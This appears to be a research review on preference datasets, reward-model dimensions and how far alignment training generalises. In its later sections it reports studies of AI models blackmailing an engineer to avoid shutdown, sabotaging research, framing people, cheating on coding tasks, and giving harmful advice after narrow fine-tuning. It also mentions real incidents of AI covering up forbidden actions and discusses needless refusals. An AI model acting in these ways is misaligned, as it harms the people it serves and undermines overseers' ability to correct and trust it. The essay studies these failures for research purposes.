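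If the two answers in every pair are equally warm, the regression's value $z$ for warmth is always zero, so $\beta z$ is zero whatever $\beta$ is. Every weight $\beta$ on warmth therefore fits the votes equally well, and collecting more votes on such pairs would not narrow down the weight.

A feature is rarely absent from a dataset entirely, but one that seldom differs between the two answers in a pair causes almost the same problem. If it differs in $n$ pairs, the standard error of its win rate is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a feature that differs in 16% of them has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If it differs in only 0.1%, the standard error is about 16 points, which is too large to detect most preferences. Generating more pairs that differ in the feature would fix this, but hiring more raters for the same pairs wouldn't.

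PRISM and Community Alignment show that what a model can learn from raters' votes depends on the answers they compare. Raters for both datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and vary in style, tone and whether the model engages with topics such as abortion. Community Alignment used one model and asked it for four answers with diverse values. Those answers have a fairly consistent style but differ in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or mention the environment. PRISM's votes are therefore more useful for learning when a model should engage with a topic, while Community Alignment's are more useful for learning what it should say.

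A developer can run this check before paying for votes, because finding and naming the features requires only the answers. If the answers rarely differ in the attribute the developer cares about, discovering this before hiring raters saves money.

Some behaviours can be measured in preference data but have no detectable effect on which answers people prefer. In Community Alignment, 12% of answers make their advice depend on the user's circumstances instead of giving a firm recommendation. Making advice conditional in this way changed the win rate by only 1 percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant.

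Even a strong preference may be misread. Mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate in Community Alignment by 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes. The raters were probably objecting to irrelevance, but a reward model trained on their votes could learn to penalise environmental advice even when a user asks for it.

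### Preferences that reverse between datasets

To compare datasets directly, the team had GPT-5 mini label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Some preferences were consistent across datasets, with raters generally favouring direct, concrete answers and structured formatting.

Other features helped an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in Anthropic's data. An informal tone helped on LMArena but was the feature PRISM's raters disliked most. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed the harms of an idea, but these traits hurt an answer in Community Alignment.

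Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, which can hide preferences that differ between the datasets. Suppose informality raises the win rate by 10 points in one dataset and lowers it by 10 in another of the same size. Its effect in the combined data is about zero, so anyone counting preferences there would leave it out, even though both groups of raters care about it.

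Raters within one dataset can disagree in the same way. Most people in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's own weight on this one feature from up to 16 conversations raised the AUC for predicting that person's other votes by as much as 1.1%, a small gain that required no new attribute labels.

### Votes against refusals

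The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. The refusal feature occurred in 16% of the data. In the pairs where it was strongest, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly voted for the less safe answer.

Vodrahalli and colleagues studied votes from the same website and found no such category. They used an earlier set of conversations, which may explain part of the difference. But a model used to find stylistic reasons is also likely to describe the winning answer as clear or thorough without mentioning that the losing answer was a refusal.

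Movva and colleagues then tested how these votes affect a reward model. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on LMArena's votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The team swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark changed by no more than the margin of error.

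This improvement took no new labels, but the corrected model still got more than half of the safety items wrong, and the team didn't use it to train a policy. Swapping the labels also assumes that refusing was right in all 1,000 pairs. Users have good reason to vote against needless refusals, so a developer who wants appropriate refusal should have someone read the pairs before swapping the labels.

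The same votes determine the site's leaderboard. After the swap, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Principal components of preferences

Principal component analysis is a more traditional way to count dimensions. It finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

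Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied principal component analysis to 550,000 preference pairs in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They used a frozen model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and subtracted the rejected answer's list from the chosen one's. Each principal component of these differences served as a separate reward model. They call these Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs).

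With a 2-billion-parameter model, the first component alone scored 73.5% on RewardBench, about the same as the 73.3% of a single-score model trained on the same data. Other components were much better than the single-score model on particular qualities. On humour, one component picked the better answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0%. The team also combined components, using a few examples of each quality to set the weights. Adding components improved the results until about 100 of the 2,048 available were in use.

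Much of the benefit came from having many directions to choose from, so the result doesn't mean that people have 100 kinds of preference. Across five qualities, the single-score model averaged 71.4%, a combination of random directions 84.8%, and a combination of principal components 90.0%. Random directions therefore provided almost three quarters of the gain, but about a third with an 8-billion-parameter model. The 96.4% for humour is also somewhat inflated, because the team picked the best of 100 components using the same small test set that produced the score.

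The components also contain little information about what raters chose. If $z$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, principal component analysis works from the average of $z z^\top$, a table of how the numbers in $z$ vary together. Swapping the two answers turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $z z^\top$ unchanged. The votes can affect the components only through the average of $z$, which the method subtracts first. Principal components therefore mostly describe preferences that could be measured, and further votes are needed to show which of them people express.

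The components are also difficult to name. Luo and colleagues didn't examine theirs by hand. When Movva and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with principal components, only 4.9 of 32 had a description that passed their test, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder.

### Shortening a list of principles

Some developers train models with a constitution, a written list of principles for judging answers. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how many of these principles are redundant. They collected 185 principles from AI research and psychology and had Llama 3 8B use each one to choose between answers in the same 1,800 conversations. They then linked principles that tended to favour the same answers.

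The principles formed six clusters. After the team removed principles that were redundant, weakly linked to others or unstable in their cluster, 14 remained. Applying the same method to 58 of Anthropic's principles left 15.

To see what the removed principles had contributed, the team trained one model on all 58 and another on the 15.

| Test | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.580 | 0.679 |
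| Exaggerated caution (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Handling requests for misuse | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter list did about as well or better, so most of the 58 principles added little in this experiment. The clusters are less convincing. When given a principle to follow, Llama chose the answer that people had preferred only 57.8% of the time on average, and 62.5% with the best of the 185. If a small model follows principles poorly and falls back on its own preferences, different principles will look more alike than they are. The researchers named one of the six clusters "Diverse principles", which suggests that they found no clear theme in it.

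In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) infer principles from preference votes. A language model proposes principles that could explain individual votes. The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each remaining principle predicts the votes. It then returns the best $n$. The user chooses $n$, so this method can't show how many principles a dataset contains. By default, it also discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the response pairs.

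The method can miss important preferences too. When Movva and colleagues ran it on LMArena, none of its top ten principles captured the preference for unsafe answers or for headings and lists. Both features occur in more than 10% of the data, so the frequency cut-off alone doesn't explain why they were missed.

A list of principles that predicts votes well isn't necessarily the right list. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares the original method with a version that rewrites weak principles. The two produced noticeably different principles but predicted votes with almost the same accuracy, 64.5% and 65.5%.

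A fixed list of dimensions doesn't specify their weights. A language model given the original method's full list of principles supplied its own weights, and it chose the same answer as a simple majority vote among the principles only 73% of the time.

### Nine scores that behave like fewer than two

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models support people in distress. An AI judge scored the conversations on nine dimensions, and the first principal component accounted for 71% of the variance in the scores.

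If component $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the variance, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

When one component accounts for 71%, the value is highest if the other eight share the remaining 29% equally, which gives 1/(0.504 + 0.011) = 1.94. The nine dimensions therefore behave like fewer than two.

The same study shows that a single score can hide a large decline in one behaviour. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint, the dimension that measures knowing when not to give advice, fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the overall score for all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. If the overall score is a simple average, advice restraint accounts for 0.27 of that fall. A developer who saw only the average would have noticed a slight decline without knowing its cause. The decline was also easy to fix, since telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the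 problem raised its advice-restraint score by 3.46 points.

The low count fairly described how most models differed, but a new model didn't have to follow the same pattern. The count also depended on which questions the judge answered. The team removed two redundant dimensions and let a language model propose new ones. The final 11 dimensions overlapped less than the original seven.

### Halo effects

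Scores can also move together because the judge's overall impression affects all of them. This is the halo effect, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces to 1920 research on human raters.

Suppose nine attributes are independent and each has a variance of 1. A judge then adds the same overall impression, also with a variance of 1, to all nine scores. Any two scores now have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the participation ratio is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3, even though there are nine independent attributes.

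But a correlation of 0.5 could just as well be real, if answers that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to the near-identical helpfulness and correctness scores in HelpSteer2.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how difficult halo is to measure. Twelve language models scored student essays on several traits. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, and treated any remaining correlation between a judge's scores as halo. The halo estimate for the same human raters was 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only humans, but 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the AI judges. An initial comparison suggested that AI judges show at least as much halo as trained people, but a comparison on the same essays found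 no credible sign that they show more. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

The evidence on how to reduce halo is better. When six of the AI judges scored each trait in a separate request, the median estimate fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also has its judges check one criterion at a time for this reason.

A developer can afford to query an AI judge separately for each attribute, but paying people to reread an answer for every attribute is expensive. The developer could instead have different raters score each attribute on a small sample of answers. If the scores correlate much less in this sample than in the main dataset, the halo effect probably inflated the correlations there.

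The count can also be low because an attribute barely varies, as with refusal on ordinary requests. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had an AI judge compare models on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as overall. The style scores were perfectly correlated with the overall scores, which could reflect a halo effect or a judge that mostly rewards style. Safety scores were nearly the same for most models, so they would barely raise the count.

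### Are human values low-dimensional?

Some writers on AI alignment forums argue that human values themselves have few dimensions, which would make them much easier for an AI to learn. They cite Luo and colleagues' principal components, the success of short constitutions, and experiments in which a few directions inside a language model control a broad shift between good and bad behaviour.

The argument also relies on a theorem by Abbeel and Ng about learning from an expert's behaviour. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, a learner can match the expert's performance closely after watching

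$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Here $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, $\delta$ is the chance of failure, and $\gamma$ is how much future rewards count. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features but only 120 million for 10. The exact numbers mean little, because the theorem says how many demonstrations are enough, not how many are necessary. But it does show why a learner would benefit from having fewer weights to find.

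Critics reply that a small number of directions doesn't imply a simple description. A language model may represent elephants with a single direction, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. Similarly, a direction for goodness works only because the rest of the network already contains detailed knowledge of what is good. Defenders rightly answer that this knowledge must be limited, since it fits inside models of a few gigabytes along with everything else the models have learned, but a few gigabytes can hold a very long description.

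The critics have the better argument about labelling. The theorem and most of the evidence for low counts assume that the learner already recognises the features. Movva and colleagues needed only 32 features because they used an embedding model that had already learned most of the relevant distinctions from a vast amount of text. Once a model can recognise a refusal, a few hundred votes may be enough to estimate how much people dislike refusals. But teaching it to distinguish a necessary refusal from a needless one takes examples of many different requests.

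One version of the forum argument implies that if values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2 found that reward models kept improving as carefully checked pairs were added, up to 26 million. This doesn't refute the claim about values, because many of those pairs probably taught the models to recognise good answers, not how much people care about each quality. But a developer needs data for both, and the number of dimensions only helps estimate how much is needed for the second.

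## Whether training on some behaviours carries over to others

How many behaviours the training data must cover depends both on how many qualities people care about and on whether training on some behaviours carries over to others. If training a model to behave well in one kind of situation also improves its behaviour in others, a few well-chosen areas may be enough. Otherwise, each behaviour needs its own data. Suppose 40 behaviours matter and each needs 5,000 examples. Without any carry-over, the developer needs 200,000 examples. If each set of 5,000 also covers three other behaviours, the developer needs only ten sets, or 50,000 examples.

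### Four ways to train against blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic showed that models from many developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, and its good behaviour in chat didn't carry over to these tests, where it acted as an agent that could use tools such as email.

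*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same work, compares several ways to fix this. It uses three "honeypot" tests, each giving a model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option after training on different data.

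| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with reasoning about values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More cases with reasoning about values | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

(The introduction to the longer account says that the advice data reduced the rate to zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.)

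The team had Claude write scenarios resembling the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical shortcut to it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't take the shortcut. Training on these had surprisingly little effect, given how closely they matched the test. Selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for ordinary preference training worked even worse. The team thinks this reward model was also poor at identifying good behaviour in such settings.

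Changing the answers gave much better results. The researchers generated new ones with an extra instruction, such as one that made the model deeply opposed to deception, then removed the instruction before training. The model still declined the shortcut, but it now explained why.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, staff at a power grid must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and the grid's security architect asks whether to raise that limit because attacks now move faster than people can. Claude discusses the risks, suggests faster approval procedures, and leaves the choice of limit to the people responsible for the grid. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on one 28 times its size that closely resembled the test.

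The quality of the answers mattered more than the change of subject. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without that step, the trained model gave in 19% of the time, barely less often than with no training.

### Why the audit didn't improve

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test didn't improve the audit results, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

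The likely reason is that the cases shared a structure. Each had a strong goal, a tempting shortcut and a model that declined it. A model can fit all of them by learning to recognise that structure and decline the shortcut. This also works on the test, but it doesn't help when a model is tempted to misbehave in some other way. The advice data had no such shortcut, so a model trained on it had to learn more of the reasoning that the answers had in common. The team didn't look inside the models to confirm this.

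Production models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Training on a test also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then only weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

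The advice data was related to the test, though. To create the data, the team described the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and had Claude find relevant principles in the constitution. The result therefore shows that training can carry over from advising people to acting as an agent when the same principles apply, but not that such data would improve calibration or tone.

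### Documents, stories and unused tools

The team also trained models on text other than demonstrations of what to do. They suspected that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one honeypot test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They therefore generated documents about the constitution, styled as blog posts, academic papers and podcasts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. These models started from an earlier stage of training than those in the table, so the results aren't directly comparable. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. That is far more text than the advice data,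 but a model wrote it, so people didn't have to rate it.

A gain of this kind is useful only if later training doesn't undo it. Four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the documents, all received reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned before this training were still better aligned after it. This is encouraging, but reinforcement learning on coding or other tasks might have a different effect.

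Another experiment changed only the setting of the training prompts. The team took conversations in which users make harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, without changing the requests. Although the model never needed the tools, adding these versions made it improve faster on the honeypot tests, by a small but statistically significant amount. This is an appealing way for a developer with a limited budget to broaden the data, because the same requests can be reused in many settings.

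### "Often generalizes poorly"

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

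This judgement comes from a document about research priorities, so it can't be compared quantitatively with the May experiments. It still deserves weight because it probably covers models already trained with the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic had used on every production model since Opus 4.5.

In research from August 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents search for ways to fix ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and deception, one at a time. The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and the best ones also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. In a separate trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, just over 2,000 training examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

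These results suggest that a small dataset can have a large effect. However, each of the ten fixes targeted one failure, so the results are better evidence of transfer between tests of the same behaviour than between different behaviours. Anthropic also didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Narrow bad data with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

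Two controls help explain this. Training on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it. In the original data, that assistant was willing to harm its users without telling them.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but only by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly more generally, which fitted the data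 more efficiently and was more stable than learning only to give bad medical advice.

Good data can also have broad effects by reversing misalignment. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts had a narrower effect, making the models behave well in chat but not when they acted as agents. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks also worked better, and this resembles the security class control.

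### How all these results can be true

Training tends to change a model in whatever way fits the data most easily, whether that change is broad or narrow. When a well-behaved model starts producing sabotaged code, a general shift in character is apparently an easy way to fit the data. A model that already declines most shortcuts has to change little to fit more examples of declining them. This would explain why training on 10,000 examples of the model's own good behaviour had so little effect, while training on answers that included their reasons had much more.

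Safety training is also held to a higher standard. If a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of questions outside its training data, that is alarming evidence that bad behaviour spreads. Developers would consider safety training a failure if it prevented 20% of the misbehaviour outside its training data, even though the effect might be just as broad.

Lindsey's claim is also about what happens often, whereas the advice data was the best of many attempts. Kutasov and colleagues say that testing many versions of each dataset was one of the most important parts of their work, and several versions barely helped. Good behaviour can therefore carry over, but a developer can't assume that a new dataset will have this effect without testing the model in situations unlike those in the data.

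### Training on two scores and measuring three others

These experiments all measure behaviour. With a multi-attribute reward model, researchers can test for carry-over more directly by training a policy on some attribute scores and then checking the others.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 prompts. They used a mixture of two scores from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 attribute scores, to decide which of the model's answers was better. They then measured five scores on 128 other prompts. Training had used correctness and helpfulness, but not honesty, coherence or a score labelled "ArmoRM".

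With two standard training methods, performance dropped noticeably on the three untrained scores. Versions designed to be robust recovered much of it. One of these gives more weight to the pairs of answers that the policy currently fits worst:

$$w_i \propto e^{(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})/\tau}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours difficult pairs. If two pairs have losses of 1 and 3 and $\tau$ is 2, they get 27% and 73% of the weight. This weighting makes the policy rely less on the most common pattern in its training data.

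The drop is notable because helpfulness and coherence had a correlation of about 0.5 in HelpSteer2, so one might expect training on helpfulness to improve coherence. But Sahu and Wells used one small model and show the results only in charts, without exact figures. All five scores came from ArmoRM, so the test doesn't measure what people thought of the answers.

A second test had more favourable results. Sahu and Wells trained on ArmoRM's overall score for HelpSteer2 prompts, then tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They counted how often training made the answer raters chose more likely relative to the one raters rejected. This happened for 72.1% of pairs with a standard method and 77.3% with the best robust method. An 8-billion-parameter model had similar results, 72.9% and 78.0%. However, they didn't report helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and ArmoRM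 had learned from safety labels, so harmlessness wasn't entirely new.

### RMGAP: can reward models follow an unfamiliar style?

Reward models must also generalise to preferences that their labels may never have described. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this using differences in writing style. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, then four prompts that each made a different answer the best one. In a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

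Under this design, a reward model that always ranked the four answers in the same order would score at chance, choosing correctly in 50% of pairs and picking the best of four 25% of the time, because each answer is the right one for exactly one prompt.

Among 24 reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 70.0%, and picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time. A language model with 235 billion parameters did about as well on both measures (69.8% and 49.3%), so size alone doesn't ensure higher accuracy.

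Zhou and Li also rephrased each prompt in two other ways and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same. It did in 58% of cases for the Skywork model but only 16% for the large language model. Stability isn't enough, since a reward model that completely ignored the requested style would be perfectly stable.

The Skywork model learned only from overall verdicts, so its accuracy suggests that a reward model can learn something about style from them without separate style scores. But its training prompts may have included many requests for a particular style. *RMGAP* doesn't test models on styles left out of their training, and language models wrote all its prompts and answers. It also doesn't show whether a higher score would lead to a better policy.

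### What remains untested

The best evidence of transfer is for ethical conduct, where the same reasons apply in many situations. Calibration partly carries over to new subjects, and reward models can partly follow a style requested in a prompt. Some transfer is harmful. For example, training models to sound warmer also made them less accurate.

There is much less evidence on whether labels for one attribute can replace labels for another. None of these experiments shows whether training on ethical advice improves calibration or helps a model distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that look similar. A model could become much less willing to blackmail people and still refuse too many ordinary questions.

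Researchers could answer part of this question with HelpSteer2's existing labels. They could train five policies, each on a reward that omits a different one of the five scores, and have people rate the omitted attribute in each policy's answers. Comparing these ratings with those for a policy trained on all five scores would show how much each omission affected the omitted attribute. Appropriate refusal and calibration would need new data, because HelpSteer2 has no scores for either.
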